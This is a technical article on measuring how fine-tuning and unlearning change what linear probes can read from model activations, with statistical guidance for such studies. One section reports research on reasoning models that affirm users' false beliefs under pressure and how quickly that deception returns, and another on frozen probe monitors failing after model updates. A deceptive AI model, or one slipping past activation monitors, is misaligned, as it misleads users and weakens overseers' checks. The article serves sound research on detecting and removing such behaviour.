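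The two results also come from different papers, one of which measures multiple-choice accuracy while the other uses a language model to rate how much hazardous knowledge an answer reveals. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same model and questions, and include a control that had never learned the material, to find out what the linear probe missed. For now, the result is a good reason not to treat one failed linear probe as proof that the information has been erased.

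### What a never-trained model can recover

Image classifiers take little enough compute to retrain from scratch that the missing control is practical. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to make a classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. As a control, they trained ten networks from scratch without that class. Like these networks, several of the unlearned classifiers had zero accuracy on the forgotten class.

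Their activations still differed from those of the retrained networks, which had never learned the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to each other. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. On images of the forgotten class, a retrained network scored 0.80 on average against other retrained networks. The original classifier scored 0.58, and a method called SSD raised this only to 0.60, although it had removed the class completely as judged by the classifier's output.

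A difference from retrained networks doesn't show that a network still holds information about the class. Another method, Amnesiac, scored only 0.09, much further from the retrained networks than SSD, but it may have just damaged the representation. A more direct test is whether the network can relearn the class quickly. Yong and colleagues trained the networks again using five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90 per cent.

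| Network | Runs that recovered the class | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Most of the control networks, which had never been trained on the class, also reached 90 per cent, so recovery alone is not evidence that a network had retained the class. SCRUB's fast recovery is also misleading because its accuracy on every other class was zero, a result that a network would produce if it gave every image the same label.

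The results for SSD and POUR-D are more persuasive. Networks treated with either method recovered the class sooner than the never-trained networks and remained much more accurate on the other classes. Deep suppression of the output should slow relearning, so it can't easily explain why these networks were faster. Most likely they had kept something useful, although each method was run only three times.

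A linear probe would need the same control. Features that distinguish nine kinds of object may also distinguish a tenth, so a newly trained probe might identify the forgotten class even in a network that never trained on it. Only accuracy above what a probe reaches on that network could be attributed to information that unlearning left behind.

### A context that remains readable

Researchers can also use unlearning to change how a model responds to a context without trying to remove the information that identifies that context. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often affirmed a user's false belief when their instructions pressured them to please the user, even if they answered correctly without that pressure.

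Counterfactual distillation trains a model to respond under pressure as it would without pressure. After 500 steps of LoRA training, deceptive answers fell from 66.6 to 0.7 per cent for QwQ and from 50.4 to 2.5 per cent for R1. Newly trained linear probes could still distinguish prompts with pressure from neutral ones with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent before the LoRA training.

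High accuracy is unsurprising here because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. Probes could probably separate them in almost any competent language model, even one that had never learned to deceive. They detect the situation that triggers deception rather than the deception itself. When Tang and Khanna tried to predict which questions the original models would answer deceptively, their probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1 (guessing gives 0.5).

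Fine-tuning changed the direction between neutral and pressured prompts much more in late layers than in early ones. Tang and Khanna defined this direction as running from the average neutral activation to the average pressured activation. At layer 8, the directions before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1. At layer 56, the average position of the pressured activations along the original model's direction moved from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. A probe fixed to the original direction would therefore score pressured prompts very differently after fine-tuning, even though a newly trained probe still separates them from neutral ones.

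We can't interpret the change of sign without knowing where the neutral activations were before and after training, because zero is not necessarily the boundary between the two groups. If the neutral activations started near −171, the pressured activations in QwQ may now look neutral along this direction. If the neutral activations also moved by about 350, training may have shifted all the activations together.

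Tang and Khanna suggest that the models still detect the pressure but that a late-layer shift counteracts its effect. This would help explain why the deception returns so easily. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples raised the rate at which answers repeated the false claim from 1.1 to 65.2 per cent in QwQ and from 4.9 to 82.5 per cent in R1. Fine-tuning the original models on the same examples made them repeat the false claim on only 44 and 31 per cent, respectively, of the questions where they had previously not done so. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much easier it was to restore the behaviour than to create it, because the original models had been harder to sway on those questions. A more direct test of the explanation would reverse the layer-56 shift during a forward pass and check whether the deceptive answers return.

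The models' outputs provide better evidence that their use of the context changed. On prompts with pressure, the share of QwQ's reasoning texts that mentioned the user fell from 99.8 to 34 per cent, although probes could still detect the pressure in its activations. The training had also weakened QwQ's response to instructions in general. It kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it was instructed to keep, down from 27, and followed harmless formatting instructions less often.

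A modified training method avoided most of this damage. It taught the models to mention the pressure before answering honestly, and gave them practice with legitimate instructions. QwQ's deceptive answers fell to 1.0 per cent, and it still kept 28 secrets and mentioned the user 99.4 per cent of the time. Two versions of a model can therefore be almost equally honest under pressure but use the same context very differently.

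### When decodability falls as well

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge in Pre-trained Transformers*, Mosbach and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning could substantially raise or lower probing accuracy, depending on the model, the fine-tuning task and the property. The changes were usually larger in higher layers. Few of the gains exceeded what a better way of combining token activations achieved with the original model, so higher accuracy didn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning had added linguistic knowledge.

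*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more recent counterexample, in which ordinary fine-tuning reduced decodability even for fresh probes. A frozen probe can fail just because the property has moved to a different direction, as may have happened at layer 56 of the deception models. A fresh linear probe can find the new direction, so if it also fails, the property may be gone, or it may remain in a form that a linear probe trained on the available examples can't detect.

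Such a decline is compatible with the results from the artificial language, where probe accuracy also fell eventually. Long training, a high learning rate or strong weight decay could all make the slow decline happen sooner. Probing a model only before and after fine-tuning can't show whether its behaviour changed before its probe accuracy did, because both changes may be complete by the second measurement.

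Later layers can't use information that the activations they receive no longer contain, so fine-tuning can't remove information from those activations before the later layers stop using it. They can, however, keep using information that a linear probe can no longer decode. Suppose a property is present when two entries of an activation have the same sign and absent when their signs differ. A linear probe on those entries may do no better than chance, while a later layer can multiply them and recover the property perfectly. If fine-tuning changed a representation from a linear form to this one and the later layers adapted, linear probing accuracy would drop sharply without any change in the model's output.

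## What should a study measure before it claims that a representation has changed?

Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning have to measure probing accuracy, noise tolerance and functional sensitivity separately. They also have to make a few choices before anyone sees the results.

### Fix the dataset and the layer

Both models should process the same sentences, and the probes should use the same training and test sets, layer and token position. Otherwise a difference in the data can look like a difference between the models. If the sentences come in pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", both members of a pair should be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the probe is tested on a sentence that is nearly identical to one it was trained on.

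Some test examples should be hard to classify from familiar words alone. Reblitz-Richardson's context-dependent pairs are of four kinds, including pairs that differ only in the motive for an action and pairs that differ only in the person it affects. Probes trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth were 84.8 per cent accurate on the finished OLMo-2 1B, compared with 59.8 per cent for a word-counting classifier. If fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a test like this, a change in vocabulary features would be a less likely explanation.

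Researchers should choose the layer using only the training data, or report results for every layer. Luo and colleagues trained a probe after each layer and reported the best test accuracy. That method suits checking whether deleted rules remain anywhere in the network, but it is a poor way to compare two models because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, show that the best probe score across several layers can be high by chance. They probed Pythia-70M's activations for signs that the model had memorised a text. When they shuffled the labels, the best score over five layers still reached 0.929 or more about one time in 20. This is partly because they count an accuracy of 10 per cent as 90, since a probe that gets nearly every label wrong still separates the classes. Some of their trained models produced such reversed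 probes, and raw accuracy would have made the information appear to be gone.

### Score a frozen probe and a fresh probe

A researcher trains a frozen probe on the original model's activations and applies it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The researcher also trains a fresh probe on the fine-tuned model's activations, using the same sentences and training settings.

Suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation, so that $h$ becomes $Rh$. A fresh probe can rotate its weights to match:

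$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) + b = w^\top h + b .$$

If the representation is rotated, a retrained probe can rotate its weights to match, and its accuracy, margins and critical noise are then the same as before. A frozen probe still uses the old weights $w$ and may fail completely. For example, if a 90-degree rotation moves a concept from the first coordinate to the second, a probe that reads only the first coordinate can do no better than chance.

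Smaller rotations can have little effect on a probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

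We can work out what a rotation should cost. If the two classes form round clouds of equal width, a rotation by $\theta$ leaves the frozen probe with a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d$ between them, and

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

In the reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.930, so $d$ is about 2.09. A 35-degree rotation would reduce $d$ to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The frozen probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

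That model also shows why the fresh score matters. The frozen probe's score fell only 0.011 from its 0.908 on the base model, but it was 0.033 below the fresh probe's score. Fine-tuning had made the two classes easier to separate, which hid part of the damage to the frozen probe.

A frozen probe can also fail without any rotation. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $t$ to every activation, every score changes by $w^\top t$. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but all the examples may end up on one side of the boundary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen probe that stopped flagging harmful text for this reason, although the harmful and harmless activations remained separable. Researchers should therefore report a frozen probe's accuracy at its original threshold as well as its AUC.

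If only the frozen probe fails, the property has moved, but if both the frozen and fresh probes fail, it has become harder to decode linearly. A frozen probe that clearly outperforms a fresh one points to a problem in training the fresh probe, which could have learned the same boundary.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed both kinds of failure. In one experiment, frozen probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto then fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, $h \mapsto Ah + c$, without using any labels. With this map, the frozen probes regained their original performance in all nine tests. The information must still have been linearly decodable, because

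$$w^\top(Ah+c)+b = (A^\top w)^\top h + (w^\top c + b)$$

is itself a linear probe on the new activations. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the activations had also changed shape.

In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep 64 chosen words decodable, then continued training without that objective. Within 2,000 steps, the AUC of even newly trained probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.79–0.81, close to the 0.77–0.79 of a model never trained with the objective. A frozen probe alone could not have distinguished a loss of decodability from a change in the direction that encodes the words.

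### Probes deployed as monitors

Companies can use probes as inexpensive monitors for harmful requests or leaks of personal data. The probe is usually frozen, but the model it monitors may change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two models after common updates. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of the probe tests on fine-tuned models, depending on the type of fine-tuning, but in only 1.9 per cent of tests after quantisation, which stores numbers in the model with fewer bits. In 42 cases that Duan examined further, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC.

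Duan's and Tsatsos's results agree where they overlap, although Duan's look worse for frozen probes. Both trained on the XSTest prompts, but Duan did so for only one of four monitors. That monitor was the most stable, with a median loss of 0.005 across all updates, whereas probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of tests. How long a frozen probe lasts seems to depend heavily on the property it detects.

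An operator should therefore retest a monitor on labelled examples after every fine-tuning run. If it has failed, a map like Dingeto's may repair it, provided the operator still has the old model to supply matching activations. In Duan's tests, such maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. (Duan's standard was lenient, since regaining half of the lost AUC was enough, but most of the reported recoveries were nearly complete.)

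A study should also check the probe's threshold, because false positives can rise even when AUC changes little. On a second set of prompts, the AUC of Tsatsos's frozen probes changed by at most 0.042 in the reasoning models, but the probes flagged 38–68 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42 per cent.

### What "accuracy is flat" requires

A test that finds no significant difference between two accuracies may have had too few examples to detect one. To show that accuracy is flat, a study has to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

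Suppose both probes are about 75 per cent accurate and each is tested on its own $n$ independent examples. The 95 per cent interval for the difference extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.75\times0.25}{n}}$$

on either side of the observed value. Setting this to 0.02 gives $n \approx 3{,}600$ examples per model. At 95 per cent accuracy, about 900 would do. The fine-tuning experiment on three corpora appears to have used 96.

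Even with 3,600 examples, the interval extends 2 points on either side of the observed difference. If that difference is 1 point, the interval runs from −1 to 3, so the true difference could still be more than 2 points.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual test by taking an important difference, rather than no difference, as the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points, then tests separately whether the data rule out a fall of 2 points or more and a rise of 2 points or more. If both are ruled out at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can call the accuracies equivalent within 2 points. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

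Two equally accurate probes would pass only about a quarter of the time with 3,600 examples per model, and 80 per cent of the time with about 8,000.

A study needs fewer sentences if it tests both probes on the same ones, because sentences that both probes get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the difference. If exactly one probe is right on 10 per cent of the sentences, 960 sentences give an interval of 2 points either way, and about 2,100 give an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test. Reblitz-Richardson drew the 240 moral pairs from a set of 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 sentences. Splitting the full set into parts and testing on each in turn might therefore have been enough.

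These counts assume independent examples, but the two sentences of a pair share most of their words, so the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole pairs. If the study tests on each part of the data in turn, the probes also share training data. Tsatsos warns that this makes the intervals in that study too narrow, and calls the result "similar observed accuracy, not demonstrated equivalence".

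A study also has to set the limit for a meaningful change before its main run, because the choice of limit can decide the answer. Duan did this, fixing 0.05 as the loss of AUC that would matter in practice. Tsatsos's intervals for the four reasoning models all fall within 0.05 of zero, but most do not fall within 0.02.

### Report margins and critical noise, then repeat the runs

A study should show the distribution of margins at each layer alongside clean accuracy, because critical noise depends on both. It should calculate critical noise from the fresh probe, because with a frozen probe, a rotation of the representation could lower critical noise even if the two classes were as far apart as before.

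A study needs to report critical noise in both raw and RMS-normalised units, because fine-tuning can change the overall size of the activations. The addendum to Reblitz-Richardson's paper reports that activations in the declarative model were about 10 per cent smaller on average than in the other two models, and 15 to 20 per cent smaller in deep layers. The same layer can therefore have a different scale in two fine-tuned models, although the paper recommends raw units for comparisons within one layer because it treats the scale there as fixed.

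A study should train more than one probe and do more than one fine-tuning run, because the results of both depend on random choices. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, accuracy on the context-dependent pairs first reached 70 per cent at step 4,000 of pretraining with two ways of splitting the data, and at step 7,000 with two others. Duan trained three versions of one LoRA update with different seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with the median loss of 0.037 over all LoRA updates.

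More probes can't make up for too few fine-tuning runs. If a study averages $m$ probes in each of $k$ runs, the variance of its result is

$$\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{s_{\text{probe}}^2}{km},$$

where $s_{\text{run}}$ and $s_{\text{probe}}$ are the standard deviations between runs and between probes within a run. Increasing $m$ doesn't reduce the first term. Suppose critical noise varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.84, the figure for different data splits in the pretraining experiment. With five runs per corpus, the 95 per cent interval for a difference between two corpora would be about 1.2 either way. The original gap between the declarative and control models was 1.31, so five runs would barely be enough to detect it.

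Measuring directions for properties unrelated to safety is a useful control. Tsatsos built 38 such directions from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction did, so the rotation was not evidence of a change specific to safety.

### Intervene in both models

None of these measurements involves the model's output. Rupa and Andy tested five unlearning methods on a small transformer that had memorised one sentence. A probe for that sentence remained 100 per cent accurate after each method. Four of the methods gave the same pattern on Pythia-70M, although they changed the log-probability of its output by up to 62 nats (units of natural logarithm). A study therefore has to record what each model does both normally and when the researcher alters the property.

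The researcher should find the property's direction separately in each model, because fine-tuning may have moved it. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation tested at one checkpoint may not hold at another. The main test should swap the property's value between matched inputs. If the researcher also moves activations by a fixed distance, that effect should be reported separately. Random directions provide a baseline, and a separate probe can check whether the intervention changed the property as intended.

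In Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe used to recognise memorised text. The probe's recognition score, after subtracting a baseline, fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at the layer where they removed it. The log-probability of the memorised text fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, so a typical token lost no more than about 11 per cent of its probability. The model could still recite the text without that direction. Dingeto likewise found that patching activations hardly affected behaviour, even when a probe could read the chosen words. Null results like these support claims only about the tested direction.

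### Which claims the results support

In the table, "same" means the measure passed an equivalence test, and "changed" means the interval over repeated runs excludes zero. If neither is true, the result is inconclusive. Accuracy and critical noise come from fresh probes, and noise is in normalised units.

| Accuracy | σ* | Intervention effect | Claim supported | Rival explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
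| Same | Same | Same | No important change at this layer, for this dataset | The property changed at another layer or in a non-linear form |
| Same | Changed | Same | Typical distances from the boundary changed | The activations changed shape in ways that RMS normalisation misses |
| Same | Same | Changed | The output's dependence on this direction changed | The model now uses another copy, or the intervention was less clean in one model |
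| Same | Changed | Changed | Margins and the direction's effect both changed | The swap now moves activations a different distance, which could explain both |
| Changed | Same | Same | Linear decodability changed | A few examples close to the boundary crossed it |
| Changed | Changed | Same | Linear decodability changed, but this direction's effect did not | σ* changed only because accuracy did |
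| Changed | Same | Changed | Linear decodability and the direction's effect changed | Fine-tuning altered the model generally, including unrelated properties |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | All three measures changed | General damage, or a move to a form that linear methods miss |

No row supports the claim that a model has lost a property altogether, because linear probes and interventions along one direction can each miss part of it. The fine-tuning experiment on three corpora comes closest to the second row but meets none of that row's conditions.

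### Does critical noise earn its place?

Reblitz-Richardson argues for measuring critical noise because it can keep changing after probing accuracy reaches its ceiling. One objection is that, for a linear probe, the margins already determine critical noise. Another is that only an intervention can show what the model uses.

Both objections are right, but measuring critical noise takes almost no compute. Running the model once on each sentence provides the activations for every layer, and the rest is arithmetic on stored scores. Even with random noise draws, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on 37 checkpoints, with three new data splits for each, in about 50 minutes on a laptop, or roughly 27 seconds per test.

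Interventions take far more compute than collecting activations. With 3,600 sentences, one target direction and ten random ones, testing two models at a single layer takes 79,200 further runs, compared with 7,200 to collect all the activations. Covering 16 layers takes nearly 1.3 million, although each run can start from the altered layer. These totals grow with each additional fine-tuning run.

The case for measuring critical noise would be stronger if it predicted something that researchers couldn't learn as easily in another way, such as which monitors will fail after an update. Duan tried to predict this from information available beforehand. Adding margin statistics and other measures of the activations' geometry raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses only from 0.681 to 0.703, but Duan did not test critical noise.

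For now, it makes sense to report critical noise as a summary of the margins and to use any remaining budget for more fine-tuning runs and an intervention. Non-linear probes are an exception because their boundaries can curve, so there is generally no simple formula for their accuracy under noise. Adding noise to the activations is a practical way to measure it.
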